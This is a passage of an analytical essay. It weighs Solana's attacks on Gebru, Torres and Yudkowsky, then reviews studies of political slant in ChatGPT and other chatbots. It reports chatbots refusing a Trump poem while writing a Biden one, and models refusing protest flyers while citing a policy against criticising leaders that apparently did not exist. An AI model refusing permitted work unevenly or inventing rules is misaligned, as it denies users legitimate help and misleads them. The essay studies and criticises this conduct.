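Solana spends most of his article on a 2023 talk by Gebru, based on her work with the philosopher Émile Torres. The two published the full paper in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present physical and mental limits. Longtermists give great moral weight to the people who might live in the distant future.

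In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion between Gebru and Torres, Torres explains how transhumanism grew out of eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Some later proposed a superior species that would replace humanity, an idea that became transhumanism. A modern movement revived the idea around 1990 and added genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI as ways to achieve it. Gebru and Torres argue that people influenced by this tradition now fund and lead much of the work on AGI, and that the prejudices of the early eugenicists survive among them.

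Solana objects that this is guilt by descent, and he is right about the part of the argument that rests on history, because an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true or harmful. DAIR's page on the paper also links to an article about how eugenics shaped statistics, and Gebru's own studies of bias depend on statistics.

The claim that the prejudices survive is more serious, because it is about the present. Torres points to leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Solana concedes that Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher central to the study of existential risk, once wrote a racist email, for which Bostrom has apologised. These examples are evidence about individuals, and are not enough to show that prejudice explains why companies are building AGI. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* adds that some of Torres' other examples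 are repugnant thought experiments of a kind common throughout academic philosophy.

Solana's "translation" of the talk is that people who want to build AGI "are basically Nazis". According to Globaia's summary of the 2024 paper, the claim is about ideologies, and many people in AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. But Torres does apply labels such as "neo-eugenicist" to named people, so Solana didn't invent the personal accusation.

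The paper also contains an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. According to an abstract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. Engineers can check a translation program against good translations, but nobody can list everything that a machine meant to do anything might do. Developers can test a general model for particular dangers, which helps, but not for dangers nobody has thought of. Solana calls Gebru's worry about unpredictability "reasonable, if debatable" and moves on.

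### Do the people who fear AGI want to build it?

According to Solana, Gebru said in the talk that building AGI was the grand mission of Bostrom, Musk, Yudkowsky, Thiel and Altman. Solana accepts this about Altman but calls the rest "an incredible string of lies", because some of these men are famous for warning about AGI. The record is more mixed than either Gebru or Solana suggests.

Gebru was wrong about Yudkowsky's position in 2023, when he was campaigning to stop AGI. But in 2000 Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute originally meant to build a superhuman AI. Torres says Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s, as he began to worry that such a machine might destroy humanity. Solana's statement that Gebru reversed "nearly everything they've ever said" overlooks this period.

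Both sides can find support in Bostrom's writing. He wants humanity to develop advanced technology eventually, but he puts safety far ahead of speed. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that delaying space settlement loses an immense number of possible future lives, which sounds like a reason to hurry. But he argued that extinction would lose all of them, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

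*Whose Safety?* (2026), which restates the case made by Gebru and Torres, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives members of these movements to develop AGI first. Musk fits this description best, though it describes Yudkowsky badly. Solana is right that Musk fears AGI, but Musk has repeatedly responded by helping to build it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* notes that he co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. He announced another AI company, xAI, in July 2023, a few months after signing the letter.

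Solana criticises Gebru for praising a small translation company, Lesan, without disclosing her partnership with it. But when he defends Thiel as a man of nuanced views whom he has known for fifteen years, the body of the article doesn't mention that Solana works for Thiel's firm, Founders Fund.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru and three of her co-authors on that paper replied with a statement, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so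 that people can recognise it. But they objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, and wanted attention on companies that exploit workers and concentrate power.

These are substantive reasons, so Solana doesn't need jealousy to explain them. He also finds it incoherent to call AGI both a marketing ploy and a danger. Gebru answered that point in an interview on the podcast Reimagining the Internet. She said that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from ordinary regulation and makes the products seem more capable than they are. She mentioned a report of a doctor who assumed that ChatGPT's diagnoses must be accurate. On this view, the exaggeration is itself dangerous because people rely on systems they shouldn't trust.

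Solana is right, though, that the two camps had more in common than Gebru acknowledged. In its FAQ, the institute recognized the problems of discrimination, harm to workers and concentrated economic power. Models have also become much more capable since 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss powerful systems as imaginary.

Solana agrees with Gebru more than the tone of his article suggests. He shares her concern about deepfake pornography, which Pirate Wires had covered. He agrees that people need context when they search for information and shouldn't hand their critical thinking to a supposedly all-knowing machine. He also accepts that if OpenAI did manage to "replace everything", power would probably become more centralised than ever before, which had been one of his main worries in February.

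### "Bomb the Data Centers"

Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, published a few days before the article on Gebru, responded to an essay by Yudkowsky in TIME. Yudkowsky thought the pause letter was too weak. He wanted the large computing clusters shut down and an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted governments to track the sale of advanced chips and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

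Solana's main objection is that this licenses violence. He doesn't expect Yudkowsky to attack anyone, and suspects that most people who predict doom don't fully believe it, since they live ordinary lives. But he fears that someone unstable will take the prediction literally. Yudkowsky was asking governments to enforce a ban, which is different from inviting individuals to attack engineers. Solana also exaggerates when he writes that Yudkowsky preferred a greater risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot, since the proposal concerned future training runs. But Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI "above preventing a full nuclear exchange", which is alarming even without exaggeration. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, which attacks the TESCREAL movement, also criticises its members for proposing policies that could make nuclear conflict more likely.

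Next, Solana asks for evidence. He agrees that a sufficiently advanced AGI would be too intelligent to predict, but he calls Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories and builds artificial life, "magic". He compares it to Edward Teller's suggestion in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Work on the bomb continued, and the world survived. The comparison is less reassuring than Solana intends, because physicists had done the calculations before they tested a bomb, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for AGI. Proof of an "actual, impending, literal apocalypse" may come too late to be useful. Still, Yudkowsky was asking governments to accept a well-understood danger to avoid a speculative one, and Solana can reasonably expect strong evidence for that trade.

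He also argues that fear of AI has become a way for people in technology to show they are clever. This may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He argues the same way against Gebru, attributing her views to a desire for attention.

Solana doesn't accuse either Yudkowsky or Gebru of censorship. Yudkowsky's ban would restrict what companies may build, not what chatbots may say. The accusation would have been easier to make against Gebru, because companies do turn research on bias into chatbot rules, but Solana instead attacks her reasoning, honesty and motives. His complaints about the two don't depend on OpenAI's political restrictions on ChatGPT, so his charge of censorship covers only part of what Pirate Wires has published against AI safety.

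## Was ChatGPT slanted, and did safety work cause it?

The best-known evidence that ChatGPT was slanted came from February 2023, when it wrote a poem about Biden but refused to write one about Trump. Brookings reproduced the result in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump. Brandon Scott Gorrell of Pirate Wires had already noted in February that other people had gotten admiring poems about Trump.

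These reports can all be true. OpenAI kept changing the model, and a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed in one conversation and fail in the next. Suppose a chatbot refuses 30% of requests for a poem about a president, whether the president is Biden or Trump. A user who asks once for each has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting a Biden poem and a Trump refusal. If 1,000 people try this, about 210 will have a screenshot that seems to prove left-wing bias, about 210 will have one that seems to prove the opposite, and people will share whichever they find more interesting.

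Now suppose someone sends each request fifty times, always in a fresh conversation. The same even-handed chatbot would refuse each request about 15 times, and a gap of ten or more refusals would occur by chance in only about one in 25 experiments. If the chatbot refused the Trump request 40 times and the Biden request 5 times, a gap that large would be practically impossible by chance. Even then, the result would cover only one request and one version of the product. To show a general slant, researchers need many topics as well as many repeats.

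### The tests of 2023

David Rozado covered more topics by giving ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires, mostly in January 2023, and often told it to choose one of the listed answers. In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), he reported that 14 questionnaires placed it on the left and one in the centre. When he asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it usually claimed to have none. Rozado objected to it taking sides on questions of value, such as abortion or the death penalty, while claiming to be neutral. He did not object to a chatbot saying that vaccines don't cause autism, because evidence can settle that question.

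In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) had a model respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, 100 times to account for randomness in its answers. They asked it to answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Its own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its "Democrat" answers, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation with its "Republican" answers was −0.12, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. On 62 questions with no political content, the model's own answers agreed strongly with both.

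The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought this proved very little. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they pointed out that Motoki and his co-authors had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. They then gave ChatGPT the 62 statements. GPT-4, the model available to paying users, declined to give an opinion on 84% of them, and the free GPT-3.5 declined on 53%. When the researchers made the models choose from a list, both answered directly about 80% of the time. Few people talk to a chatbot that way, so a forced-choice test can produce opinions that users would rarely see.

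They also reported a more damaging discovery by Colin Fraser. The prompt asked for the model's own answer, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's. When Fraser put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" answers mostly agreed with the Republican ones. So the layout of the prompt may have produced much of that 0.96.

The model's impersonations are a weak baseline for measuring bias. When Motoki and colleagues asked it to answer as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican, its answers were closer to the ones it gave when impersonating a Democrat. They counted this as further evidence of bias, but it could equally mean that the model was bad at impersonating people, including Republicans.

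Rozado had tested ChatGPT itself, so the complaint about the wrong model doesn't apply to his results, but the one about forced choice does. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, later checked how much the questionnaire matters. They put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 ways and mostly let the models answer freely. Some statements came from the Political Compass and others from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. The Political Compass exaggerated GPT-3.5's bias. Models adjusted to behave as assistants still leaned left, though the measurements were often unstable.

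In April 2023, Brookings tested ChatGPT for consistency by giving it each statement and its opposite in separate conversations. ChatGPT supported a right to abortion, single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on high incomes, and rejected the opposite of each. But it rejected both the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and the statement that it would be bad policy, so testing only one of the two would have suggested a view that ChatGPT didn't have.

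In early 2023, ChatGPT leaned left on many disputed questions, at least when it answered them. Nobody had good measurements of how far it leaned in ordinary use.

### How chatbots compare now

Researchers have since begun asking people to judge chatbots' ordinary answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw a leftward lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions.

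In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected five chatbots' answers to 200 questions from Reddit posts about 20 issues, such as gun control and immigration. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and then rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | People on the liberal side | People on the conservative side |
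|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT 5.4, told to present both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |

GPT had the widest gap, about half a step on the five-point scale people used, and conservatives still rated its answers slightly above neutral on average. On school vouchers and the protection of hate speech, most of the chatbots pleased conservatives more. Grok's score looks balanced because Grok leaned left on some issues, such as abortion, and right on others, such as deportation. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites conflicting evaluations of Grok, one that puts it with the left-leaning majority and another that found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

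People can dislike an answer because it is true, so approval doesn't measure accuracy. Stray and his co-authors reduced this problem by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over disputes about facts. The last row of the table suggests that GPT's lean was avoidable, since a version that gave each side a paragraph gained a good deal of approval from conservatives and lost little from liberals.

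AI companies have also tested their own models for political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. One of its models graded the answers for faults such as offering personal opinions or covering one side more fully. On a scale where 1 is very biased, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 did about 30% better. Bias appeared mostly when the questions were emotionally charged, and angry liberal questions caused more of it than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias, but that figure includes conversations unrelated to politics, which makes it less impressive than it sounds.

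Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 paired prompts that request the same kind of help for opposing political positions. Claude graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it published the prompts and checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgements. Anthropic also gave Claude standing instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 none, which may have made Claude look better by comparison.

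Claude does well in Anthropic's test, but in the Reddit study people on the liberal side liked its answers more. These results are compatible because Anthropic's paired prompts test whether a chatbot will work as hard for a conservative as for a liberal, while the Reddit study looked at what it writes when nobody has requested a side. National Review's complaint in January 2023 was mostly about lopsided refusals, the kind of bias that paired prompts test for. By late 2025 no model in Anthropic's test refused more than 9% of requests, but the lean in default answers had lasted longer.

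### Training text or human feedback?

Rozado blamed the training text for the slant, while the Brookings commentators suspected human feedback. Researchers have since compared base models with the chatbots built from them, which helps show which explanation is right. They have mostly used openly released models, so the results are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

There is good evidence that the training text leans left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three model families whose sources did not overlap. Only about 5% of the documents used to train the base models were politically engaged, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. The researchers also compared the text's positions on eight policy issues with the models' positions,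 and found an average correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models already leaned the same way as their training text, which supports Rozado's guess. But eight issues is a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't prove the text caused the opinions.

The same work gives some support to the other side. For one model family, OLMo 3, the researchers also examined the data that its developers used to turn the base model into an assistant. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 6.3 to 1 in the example conversations and 4.5 to 1 in the comparisons between better and worse answers. This later training could therefore strengthen a lean that the base model already had.

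Several studies have found little slant before that stage. The base models Faulborn and colleagues tested were close to neutral. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) examined news articles written by models and found a significant shift in political bias only in the adjusted models.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) described conflicts between two countries to seven base models and the chatbots built on them, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was roughly neutral about China, while the chatbot favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the later training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its maker's home country, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time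 in eight. The models were small, and the test measured preferences between countries rather than between left and right.

Base models are also hard to test with questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that base versions of Llama and OLMo did not give yes-or-no answers to a plain question, so the researchers couldn't calculate a bias score that way. When they gave the models example answers, the later training had only a small or moderate effect on most questions, and it sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. If a base model answers erratically, its score will average out near neutral, whatever opinions it might express in an essay. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have had preferences the test couldn't bring out.

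The most likely explanation is that the training text supplies much of the slant's direction and later training makes it stronger and more consistent. In *Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado describes using such later training to turn a close relative of ChatGPT into "RightWingGPT", which consistently gave right-leaning answers. He trained it on 578 hand-picked conservative answers, along with rephrased versions of the questions, and the computing cost less than $300. Solana's claim that the values of AI staff will shape what a model thinks is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't show what OpenAI's staff did.

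The studies compare models before and after all of the later training, of which safety work is only one part, so they can't show whether safety work caused any slant. To test that properly, a developer would have to build two chatbots from the same base model that differ only in their rules about harm.

Tests of prejudice bear a little more directly on safety work, because developers do train models to avoid prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports research in which adjusted models favoured female and Black job applicants and marked down applicants with disabilities. The effects were much weaker in base models. Training against prejudice may have overcorrected for some groups and missed another, but other parts of the training could also explain the difference.

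### What OpenAI said it intended

In February 2023, when Altman admitted "shortcomings around bias", OpenAI published part of its guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. In them, OpenAI told reviewers not to favour any political group. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that OpenAI also said these workers trained ChatGPT to refuse to give opinions on controversial political questions.

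OpenAI's guidelines are evidence against the idea that it set out to build a partisan chatbot, but ChatGPT was plainly breaking them. GPT-3.5 gave a direct opinion on 39% of the Political Compass statements, and ChatGPT wrote a poem for Biden but not for Trump, despite a rule against favouring a political group. These violations fit OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's biases as "bugs".

But written instructions can't show how the reviewers applied them, or which mistakes the company noticed and corrected first. Employees who share a political outlook may overlook a slant that they would catch if it ran the other way. In the interview quoted by Brookings, Altman seemed to recognise this danger when he spoke of avoiding the "groupthink" bubbles of San Francisco and the AI field. So OpenAI could be sincere about neutrality and still be responsible for the result. Three years later, its model had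 the widest gap of the five in the Reddit study.

### Filters that misfire in other directions

Rozado did find uneven treatment in one component that was undoubtedly safety work, an OpenAI program that scored text for hatefulness. For *Danger in the Machine*, he combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, and tested the same insults on dozens of groups. The program was more likely to call an insult hateful if it was about women rather than men, or liberals rather than conservatives. The difference between the parties was real but small, with the party named in an insult accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

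This is the best evidence from 2023 that a safety tool treated political groups unequally, but it concerns the filter, not the opinions in ChatGPT's answers. The results also don't fit a simple progressive ranking of victims. The filter gave little protection to old, poor or less educated people, and white people scored just above Native Americans. The filter may have learned which groups often appear in abusive text, without anyone deciding which groups deserved protection.

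Word filters can also silence the groups who use the filtered words. The word list criticised in "Stochastic Parrots" did this to gay and transgender people, an outcome that is hard to describe as "woke".

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported refusals that have even less to do with American liberalism. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting him.

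Some models refused to write a flyer criticising leaders such as Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same sort of flyer about Trump or King Charles. As far as the Oversight Board could tell, no such policy existed. The Board used only a small number of prompts and couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training text, later training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture. It recommends that companies disclose government requests that affect a model's output, and tell users when a law, company policy or official pressure caused a refusal.
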